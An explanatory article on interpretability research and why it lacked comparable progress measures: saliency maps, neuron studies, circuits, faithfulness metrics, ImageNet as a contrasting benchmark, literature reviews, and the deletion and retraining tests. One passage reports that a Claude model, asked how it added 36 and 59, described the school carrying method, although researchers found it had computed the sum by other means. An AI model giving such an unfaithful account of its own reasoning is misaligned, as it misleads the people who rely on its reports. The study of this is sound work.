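# Why interpretability research long lacked comparable quantitative measures of progress

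## Three ways of explaining a neural network: saliency maps, neuron studies and circuits

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. Much of the older literature calls it explainable AI. Until about 2024 it had three main lines of work. Some researchers made saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Others studied single neurons, the units that make up a network, and described what each one responds to. A third group traced circuits, the sets of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. Findings accumulated in all three, but the field had no common scale for measuring how much people's understanding of networks improved from one year to the next.

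### Why the weights are not an explanation

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the inputs are the pixel values of a picture and the outputs are scores, one for each category ("pomeranian", "tennis ball" and so on). The calculation runs in stages called layers, which are made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number it passes on for a given input is its activation. A training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer classifier this way on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which took about 12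 days on a single graphics processor.

Most current language models use a later design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers forward for each position in the text. Some of its layers consist of ordinary neurons, which work on one position at a time. Attention heads sit between these layers and move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the positions before it and copies information from those with high weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the heads as routing information and the neuron layers as transforming it and retrieving facts.

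Anyone who has the network can read every weight, compute every activation and repeat the run at will. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, granted that these numbers describe the network completely, but added that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network classifies an image as a cat or a dog. There are too many numbers for a person to follow. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned weights and performs about 10 billion operations on a single picture, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*. They judge an explanation by whether a person can follow it and by its completeness, meaning how accurately it describes the system and how many situations it lets a person anticipate. A printout of every operation would be complete but impossible to follow.

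An explanation therefore has to leave things out, and it is not obvious how much it can omit and still be adequate. Lillicrap and Kording compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, though people have long tried to write one. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks trained on rich tasks are more like Go, in which case a short account of a whole network would omit much of what makes it work, but they allowed that they might be wrong. In practice, interpretability researchers mostly avoided the problem by explaining one output, one neuron or one behaviour instead of the whole network.

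### Saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to explain why a network gave a particular output for a particular input. It is usually a heat map over a photograph. Zeiler and Fergus made an early one in 2013 by moving a grey square across a picture of a pomeranian and plotting, for each position of the square, the probability their classifier gave to the correct breed. The probability dropped steeply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not a ball that was also in the picture, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

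A month later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtained a map from a single backward pass through the network. Their reasoning starts from a classifier simple enough to need no explaining, one whose score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the picture written as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular picture a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel:

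w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at the picture in question

The saliency of a pixel measures how strongly the score would react to a very small change in that pixel. It is the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel (for a colour picture, the largest of the values for the colour channels). Hiding a patch and slightly changing a pixel are different experiments, so the two kinds of map may disagree about the same picture and network. Other researchers defined "how much it mattered" in other ways, and by 2018 Gilpin and colleagues could list six more methods.

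Saliency-map papers typically presented their results as rows of photographs with the maps beside them. Simonyan and colleagues chose their photographs at random from a test set, which guards against showing only the best-looking examples. They also reported a score from an object-localization contest, but it measured how well the maps located objects, not how well they explained the classifier. Even a perfect map would be limited because, as Barez and colleagues note, it identifies the influential regions of an image without showing how the network represents those pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

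### Neuron studies

In a neuron study, researchers look at what one part of the network responds to across many inputs. They summarize the findings in a short description, such as "dog detector", and give pictures as evidence.

The simplest way to get the pictures is to run many images through the network, record one neuron's activation for each and select the images with the highest values. Zeiler and Fergus printed grids of the top nine. The grid for one unit in their fourth layer showed dog faces. The grid for another, in the fifth layer, showed nine image patches with little obviously in common. They saw that this unit was responding to grass in the background only after they traced the activation back to the pixels that had caused it. A second method, feature visualization, doesn't need a collection of images. A program changes the pixels of an artificial image step by step to raise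 the neuron's activation, and the researcher looks at the result.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used both methods in *Zoom In*, an essay from the AI company OpenAI, to study a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They concluded that it was a "pose-invariant dog detector", meaning that it responds to a dog's head whichever way the head is turned. They argued that everything in the artificial image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the image shows what causes the neuron to respond. The real photographs show what the neuron responds to in ordinary use, and whether it also responds to something else.

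Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 activates strongly for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

Before 2024, the typical result was a gallery of images with a caption and an argument. Barez and colleagues describe the early studies as largely manual, with qualitative findings, although some groups scored neurons against labelled concepts. Galleries could support fairly general accounts. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) reported that in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), early layers detect edges, and later layers use these to detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

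### Circuits

Once researchers had labelled neurons, they could study how the network computes what it detects. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, and the study of circuits is the core of mechanistic interpretability. Olah and colleagues traced the dog detector back through the layers that feed it. They found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. They used the weights between the neurons as evidence that the network had learned this structure rather than a cruder detector that reacts to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

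*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues drew a diagram of 26 heads that, by their account, are mostly responsible for this prediction. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second set uses that signal to steer a third set away from "John", and the third set copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

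Claims of this sort rest on ablation, which means removing or replacing the activation of a part and observing how the output changes. If the model stops preferring "Mary" when a head is ablated, the head was contributing to the task. Researchers have to decide what to put in the activation's place. Zero, the obvious choice, can disrupt more than the head's own contribution because later parts of the network may depend on the activation's usual level. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used the head's average activation over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This erases information about which name appears but preserves the fact that there is a name.

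Before 2024, a circuit study typically offered a diagram of this kind for one behaviour in one model, along with experiments on the circuit's parts. This study also gave scores on three criteria that its authors had devised.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Heat maps, captions and diagrams can all be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties that many earlier authors had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output.

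*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one computing the approximate answer and the other its exact last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it gave the method taught in school, carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not match what the researchers had found.

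Inspecting an explanation more closely does not show whether it is faithful to the model. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that were both good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset carried a small tag naming their source. One classifier, an older statistical model rather than a neural network, relied mainly on the tag. It lost much of its confidence when the tag was cut out, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when the tag was pasted onto a photograph of a Ferrari. The other classifier, a neural network, relied on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed. A heat map highlighting the horse would therefore be faithful for the neural network but false for the other classifier, even if both classified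 the same photograph correctly. Testing the classifiers on altered images distinguished the two cases.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They argued that an explanation's usefulness doesn't measure its faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users will soon make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

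Researchers have never used the vocabulary quite consistently. Jacovi and Goldberg found faithfulness also called fidelity, transparency and descriptive accuracy, among other names. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" more narrowly, for whether the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still treats faithfulness as something researchers estimate through various proxies, each with its own assumptions, that can give different results.

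### No common unit

The three lines of work overlapped. Zeiler and Fergus made heat maps and neuron galleries in the same paper, and the dog detector is both a labelled neuron and the end of a circuit. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that methods for scoring inputs and methods for scoring internal components both use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. But their results took different forms. A saliency map is a grid of numbers about one output, a neuron study ends in a phrase, and a circuit study ends in a diagram of how one model does one task. If a year's research produced a new way of drawing heat maps, captions for forty more neurons and a circuit for a second type of sentence, researchers had no common unit for adding these up, so they could not tell whether that year had brought more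 understanding than the last.

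## What a comparable measure of progress requires, and what papers reported instead

A comparable progress measure is a score whose meaning stays fixed across papers, methods and years, so that a difference in score shows a difference in understanding. In interpretability, a score would have to meet five conditions to qualify:

1. Different groups explain the same behaviour of the same networks, using the same data.
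2. They all compute the score in the same way.
3. Somebody has shown that explanations with higher scores give a better understanding of the network.
4. Readers know what a simple or random alternative, the baseline, would score.
5. Groups keep reporting the score for years.

Most of these conditions match how machine learning researchers already run benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list the parts of a benchmark as a problem, a standard dataset with a portion held back for testing, a metric and a public ranking. They add that the resulting score measures, at best, performance on one dataset. To conclude more from it, researchers have to state their extra assumptions and find evidence for them, as psychologists do when they infer intelligence from test answers. One such assumption is that a score tracks understanding, and a leaderboard can't provide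 the evidence for that.

### How ImageNet met the conditions

Image classification had a comparable measure from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest in which programs assigned photographs to 1,000 categories. The organisers published more than a million labelled photographs for training, and published test photographs without their labels. Teams sent their answers to a server, which scored them. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if none matched the label.

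Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5%. The winning entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. AlexNet, a neural network, cut this to 16.4% in 2012, and later winners reached 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The human error rate was 5.1% on a sample of 1,500 test photographs. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports the first program to beat it, at 4.94%, and cautions that this doesn't make machine vision better than human vision in general.

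Freiesleben and Zezulka collect tests of whether a lower error rate meant that programs had become better at classifying images in general or only at this contest. One group built a new test set by following the original recipe. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Another group tried 16 models on other image collections and again found almost the same ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the scores are good evidence of which model is better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be wrong on other images.

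ImageNet had faults, too. A program gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if it answers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". The categories changed between contests, and only 639 appeared in all of the first five. The score also became less informative over time. *BioBench* (2025) compares 46 image models and finds that ImageNet accuracy explains only about a third of the variation in how well they do on a set of scientific image tasks. But researchers could find these faults and estimate their size because so many groups had reported the same score.

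### Scoring an explanation, a method and a field

A researcher can score a single explanation, for instance by covering the pixels that a heat map marks as important and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. Averaging the result over many photographs and several classifiers gives a score for the method that produced the maps. Measuring the field's progress requires tracking the best score anybody has achieved each year, with every method tested on the same photographs and classifiers and scored by the same calculation. Even a carefully computed score for one method therefore doesn't measure the field's progress if nobody else computed theirs the same way.

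An invented case shows how easily two scores can look alike. Two laboratories study how a language model chooses between two names. The whole model is right 90% of the time, and tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. Each laboratory isolates a circuit and runs it without the rest of the model. The first laboratory's circuit is right 72% of the time, and the laboratory divides this by the model's own accuracy:

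72 / 90 = 80%

The second laboratory's circuit is right 82% of the time. This laboratory subtracts the coin's accuracy from both numbers before dividing:

(82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 80%

Both laboratories report explaining 80% of the behaviour. The first circuit would score only 55% by the second formula, and a coin flip would score 56% by the first. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, but a reader comparing the two papers will think the circuits are equally good.

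Counts of labelled neurons can also mislead when the networks differ in size. Suppose a group labels 500 neurons in a network of 1,000, and five years later labels 5,000 in a network of 100,000. The count has grown tenfold, but the labelled share has fallen from 50% to 5%. The larger count might reflect better methods, or only more staff and a bigger network. The shares are comparable only if both sets of labels passed the same test.

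The phrase "progress measure" also has a different meaning in the literature on circuits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks soon memorised their training examples, but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into rotations around a circle, using five key frequencies. They then tracked two progress measures during training: the network's error when they removed all the other frequencies, and its error when they removed the key ones. Both changed gradually before the jump, which suggests that the network had been building the general method all along.

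These quantities measure one network's progress through training, not researchers' progress in understanding networks. They also apply to only one kind of sum, because computing them requires knowing the key frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) names this as a limitation, since the technique might not generalise beyond a single task, and extends the technique to a wider family of mathematical operations.

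### Disagreement about the goal

ImageNet's organisers had a fairly clear idea of success because people largely agree on what is in a photograph. Interpretability researchers did not agree on what an explanation was for. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the reasons papers gave for wanting interpretable models and found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some authors wanted grounds for trusting a model. Others hoped to learn about causes in the world, find out whether a model would still work in new conditions, give people useful information or check decisions for fairness.

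Such aims can call for different explanations. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. To catch this, someone has to see what the model relies on. But a doctor making a diagnosis may be helped by a program that shows similar past cases, even if these don't show how the model works. Metrics for faithfulness and usefulness could easily rank the two explanations in opposite orders.

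Lipton also gave a reason measurement would be hard. The usual metrics need only a model's predictions and the correct answers. People ask for an interpretation when those metrics miss something they care about, such as whether a hiring program is ethical as well as accurate. If they could easily express the missing quality as a formula, they could test the model for it directly. This is a good argument against expecting one number for every purpose, but a weaker one against measuring how well an explanation serves one stated purpose.

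In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of more rigorous evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and compares them with explanations written by people. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as sparsity (how few elements a model or an explanation uses).

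The last level is the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim said that experiments with people should first have shown that the stand-in is a good one. They doubted that sparsity would allow comparisons without such work. One model may use few features of its input while another compares its input with few stored examples, and it's unclear how to compare these two kinds of sparsity. To learn which cheap metrics predict success in practice, they suggested filling in a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, though they admitted that every cell would be expensive.

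Some critics objected to making people the final judges. Jacovi and Goldberg rejected human judgement as a test of faithfulness, and others feared that user studies would reward simple explanations close to what users already expected. Each side therefore had reason to ignore scores from papers that followed the other.

### What the reviews counted

The most careful count of how papers evaluated their methods comes from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles with words such as "explain" or "interpret", read the papers, and kept 312 that introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning selected examples that looked reasonable. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in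 58%, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field where people would use the model, so only about 16 of the 312 papers reached Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level of evaluation.

Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, while the share with user studies stayed at about 20%. Nauta and colleagues also cite two earlier reviews with much lower figures. In 2018, Adadi and Berrada found that 5% of the papers they analysed evaluated their method and quantified the result. Nunes and Jannach found that 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Part of the difference may come from the choice of conferences, as Nauta and colleagues acknowledge. At the more application-oriented of their twelve conferences, about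 half of the papers gave only anecdotes, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones.

Later reviews show how much such a figure depends on its denominator. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, started from 18,254 papers and found 128 that had tested explanations on people, or 0.7%. That is about a thirtieth of the share in Nauta's review, but the two don't contradict each other, because Suh and colleagues looked for user studies only in papers whose title or abstract contained phrases like "user evaluation" or "human experiment". A paper that described its user study in other words, or only in the main text, counted toward the total but not the 128, so the 0.7% is best read as a lower limit.

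For their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. Of the papers, 77% presented new methods and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% contained a user study and 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The share with user studies was about half that in Nauta's review, but this may not reflect a decline, because the two reviews covered different conferences and used different ways of reading the papers.

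### Numbers without a common scale

These counts bear on two complaints about interpretability research that are easily confused. A third of Nauta's papers can fairly be criticized for not quantifying their results. The majority did quantify their results, but in ways that nobody could compare, and adding more numbers would not fix that.

Nauta and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including correctness (their word for faithfulness), compactness, and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). Of the roughly 180 papers with quantitative evaluation, 73 measured exactly one property, and most measured one or two. The single property was often coherence. A typical test of coherence compares a heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the object in the photograph. The score is precise, but it measures plausibility. If a classifier tells huskies from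 wolves by the snow in the background, a map that correctly marks the snow will score badly.

Even papers that measured the same property could report different quantities. In a common test of correctness, researchers delete the features of an input one by one, starting with those that the explanation ranks highest, and track the model's output. Some of the papers in Nauta's review reported the area under the resulting curve, some its steepness, and some the number of deletions needed to change the model's decision. For compactness, papers counted features, rules or the steps along a path through a decision tree, and counts of different units can't be compared directly.

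Researchers kept proposing new metrics after 2020. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected metrics that work without human participants from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. They listed about 30 earlier reviews of the subject but still found no agreement on which metrics to use. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, 17% of the papers proposed new metrics, or about a hundred papers in two years at three conferences. Some variety is reasonable, since a decision tree and a heat map may need different tests, but a new metric has no earlier scores to compare against.

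Baselines were often weak. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, object that most user studies compare a new kind of explanation with no explanation at all. They argue that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied, whether or not it is correct, so doing better than no explanation is poor evidence of quality. Suh and colleagues found studies that used plainly worse explanations for comparison, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Some studies simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable. Purely quantitative user studies can also be narrower. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) finds that they looked at about four properties each, while studies that combined questionnaires with interviews looked at almost seven.

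The position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) used a language model to extract the practices of 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 86% applied a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on judging the output by eye, and most reported one to three successes without mentioning how many cases they had examined. Fewer than 3% checked an explanation with a laboratory experiment.

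Zhou and colleagues then ran five methods on the same networks and the same data. The networks predict whether a given protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, and biologists have already recorded the binding site for thousands of stretches. The methods mostly disagreed about which positions mattered. The average rank correlation between any two of them was below 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, the typical explanation from each method overlapped with more than half of the site. For two other proteins, nearly all the explanations missed it. Successful examples were still easy to find, so an author who printed only one to three could have made a failing method look sound.

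An explanation that misses the binding site might still be faithful if the network relies on something else. Zhou and colleagues checked this by masking the positions each method ranked highest. For those two proteins, masking hardly lowered the network's prediction, whichever method had chosen the positions. This suggests that the explanations were wrong about the network as well as the biology. They could compare the methods only because they held the networks, data and metrics constant, which papers that each used one method had not done.

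Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that standards might have emerged by themselves if researchers had kept inventing methods, roughly as happened in deep learning, where theory trailed practice. They reply that deep learning had benchmarks, so people could see which methods worked before anyone could explain why. In explainable AI, they write, "we lack a clear empirical signal of progress". The history of ImageNet supports their reply, though it doesn't show that every useful kind of understanding needs a leaderboard. They also direct their criticism mainly at methods that promise to help users, not at research on networks for its own sake.

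### Work outside the samples

The reviews covered some parts of interpretability much better than others. Nauta and colleagues searched only titles, and they note that they will have missed papers whose titles named a specific technique, such as feature attribution. They read each paper's main text but not its appendices, where authors sometimes put further tests. They also calculated their percentages only from papers that introduced a method, so they would not have counted a study that used existing tools to explain a particular network.

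Much of the work on neurons and circuits fell outside these limits. Researchers published some of it in online journals, on company websites and in forum posts, none of which the search covered. *Zoom In*, the essay on the dog detector, did not appear at any of the twelve conferences and has none of the search words in its title. Wang and colleagues published the circuit they found in GPT-2 small two years after the search period ended. Moshkovitz and colleagues sampled later papers, 19% of which were on mechanistic interpretability, but their sample was also limited to papers accepted at three conferences.

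In 2026, Barez and colleagues judged, without giving a count, that methods in circuit research still used incompatible metrics and that many authors had not adequately compared their results with simple alternatives such as random activations. They also warned that published work may leave out failures and the share of a network that an explanation covers. The 33% and 58% from Nauta's review describe conference papers on explainable AI, most of which explained single predictions, so they are not estimates for circuit research. Evidence about circuit research has to come from the scores in individual papers.

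## Missing ground truth: how saliency maps were judged without a right answer

The ImageNet server scored entries against the correct label for every test photograph. Saliency maps cannot be scored this way, because even when a photograph is labelled "pomeranian", there is no record of which pixels led a given network to that answer. Several critics attribute the lack of comparable scores to this missing ground truth.

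Checking a saliency map requires knowing which parts of the input mattered to the network, and nobody knows this. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to a network would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore scored maps by substitutes, such as how much a map overlapped a hand-drawn outline of the object, or how far the network's output fell when they deleted the marked pixels. But these substitutes rank the same maps differently, so a good score on one of them is weak evidence that a map is right.

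Researchers could have agreed to compute the same score for saliency maps in the same way on the same network without knowing any right answers, and their numbers would then have been comparable in a narrow sense. But they could not have shown that a higher score meant a better explanation. Missing ground truth is thus a good reason to doubt what the scores meant, but a weaker explanation for why different groups computed different ones.

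### An unknown answer and a vague question

A question can lack a known right answer for two reasons. The answer may exist but researchers have no way to look it up, as with the number of fish in a lake, or the question may be too vague to have just one answer, as with "which ingredient matters most in bread?" Better instruments would help count the fish, but they can't help with the bread question until somebody defines "matters."

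Saliency maps have both problems. Samek, Binder and colleagues noticed the second one early, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). The derivatives that Simonyan and colleagues plotted show which changes to a picture would raise or lower the network's score for "car", not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. Both are reasonable questions, and they can have different answers for the same picture and network.

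When an explanation picks out a few features of an input, a reader may take it to mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features alone would be enough to produce it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published faithfulness metrics in a common notation and found that the metrics differ in which of these claims they test, which altered inputs they use, and how they combine the results. For three of the metrics, they proved that any two can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They conclude that most of this disagreement is not measurement error. A faithful explanation is one that is accurate about the model, but this definition doesn't specify which claim about the model has to be accurate.

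### Hand-drawn outlines

The easiest substitute was a human's judgment of the right answer, such as a hand-drawn outline of the object. Agreement with an outline measures plausibility, not faithfulness, as the example of the huskies and the snow showed.

Samek and colleagues gave an example in which even the object's exact shape is the wrong standard for judging a saliency map. A classifier can tell a handwritten 3 from an 8 partly by the blank paper on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. An outline of the 3 excludes that area and gives every part of the ink equal weight.

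Some researchers tried to make the human-provided answer more reliable by pasting an irrelevant object into a picture and counting any importance the saliency map assigned to it as an error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, objected that this assumes the network ignores the object. If faulty training has led the network to use it, the test penalises the map for being correct. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, add that an outline used as the right answer stays the same for every network, although two networks may use quite different parts of the picture.

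### Deleting pixels

Deletion tests use the network itself: if a map is good, the output should fall quickly when researchers delete the highest-ranked parts of the picture first. Samek and colleagues score a map by the average fall, which corresponds to the area between the output curve and its starting level:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × [ (f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L) ], averaged over all pictures

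Here f₀ is the output for the intact picture, f₁ is the output after one deletion, and L is the number of deletions. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher score is better.

An invented picture with five pixels shows how the calculation works. Two pixels are a dog's eyes, one is its nose and two are grass. The classifier's score for "dog" goes up by 0.6 if it detects at least one eye and by 0.3 if it detects the nose. It ignores the grass. Map A ranks the eyes first and the nose third. Map B puts the nose between the two eyes. Deleting pixels in each order gives these scores:

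| Pixels deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (eye, eye, nose, grass, grass) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B (eye, nose, eye, grass, grass) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Map A: (0 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.55

Map B: (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.50

Map A wins. But a researcher could just as well start from a blank picture, restore the pixels in order of importance and average the classifier's score, so that a good map brings the score up quickly:

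Map A: (0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.65

Map B: (0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.70

Map B scores better on this test, so the two tests disagree even though the classifier's workings are completely known. Map A better shows what must be removed before the classifier stops detecting a dog, while Map B better shows what is enough for it to detect one.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. In each photograph they replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, and they compared each method's order of deletion with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant, scored best on all three collections. All five researchers had helped to invent that method. They argued that the test did not favour it, because the test assumed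 only that important pixels should come first. The derivative maps did worst. They scored below random order on one collection, but at first scored above it on another with the same classifier. The collection where they scored below random order had photographs less like those the classifier had learned from.

### Unnatural pictures, and retraining

That last result points to a weakness of deletion. A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the network's output falls, the deleted squares may have been important, or the unfamiliar noise may have caused the drop. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, compare testing a network on such inputs to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology, which may get an answer but not a useful one.

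Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, the copies reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original model's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

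Hooker and colleagues added retraining to the test and called the result ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A researcher computes a saliency map for every photograph in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered photographs and measures its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the map identified the useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

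They then scored 18 ways of making maps on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. They included two controls that take no account of the network: a random ranking, and an edge detector, which is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. With the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed, the retrained networks had these accuracies on ImageNet:

| What ranked the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
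|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Derivatives | 66.75% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Random ranking | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from derivatives | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from derivatives | 10.41% |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the derivative map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a series of images leading from a black picture to the real one. Both methods were popular but did worse than chance. The two successful methods compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

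The poor results depend partly on how the researchers ranked the pixels. The maps contain both positive and negative values, and the ranking put strongly negative pixels last. The popular methods did worse than random under this ranking, but slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, so that only their size counted.

ROAR also tests a retrained network, which has the same design as the original but has learned from different pictures. Suppose the original recognises dogs by their heads, and a map correctly highlights the heads. With the heads removed, a new network can learn to recognise tails instead, with little loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that such redundancy can hide a good ranking, and recommended testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant features are gone. That helps,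 but ROAR still measures which pixels are useful to a network retrained without them, and the original may have relied on different ones.

Many groups still adopted ROAR, so it came closer than most tests to being a shared benchmark. But the training it required made results harder to compare. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which takes 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and its results cannot be compared with those of Hooker and colleagues. Later, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported that the test persistently favours blurry maps. This may have helped the two winning methods, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their maps removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

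### Randomising the network

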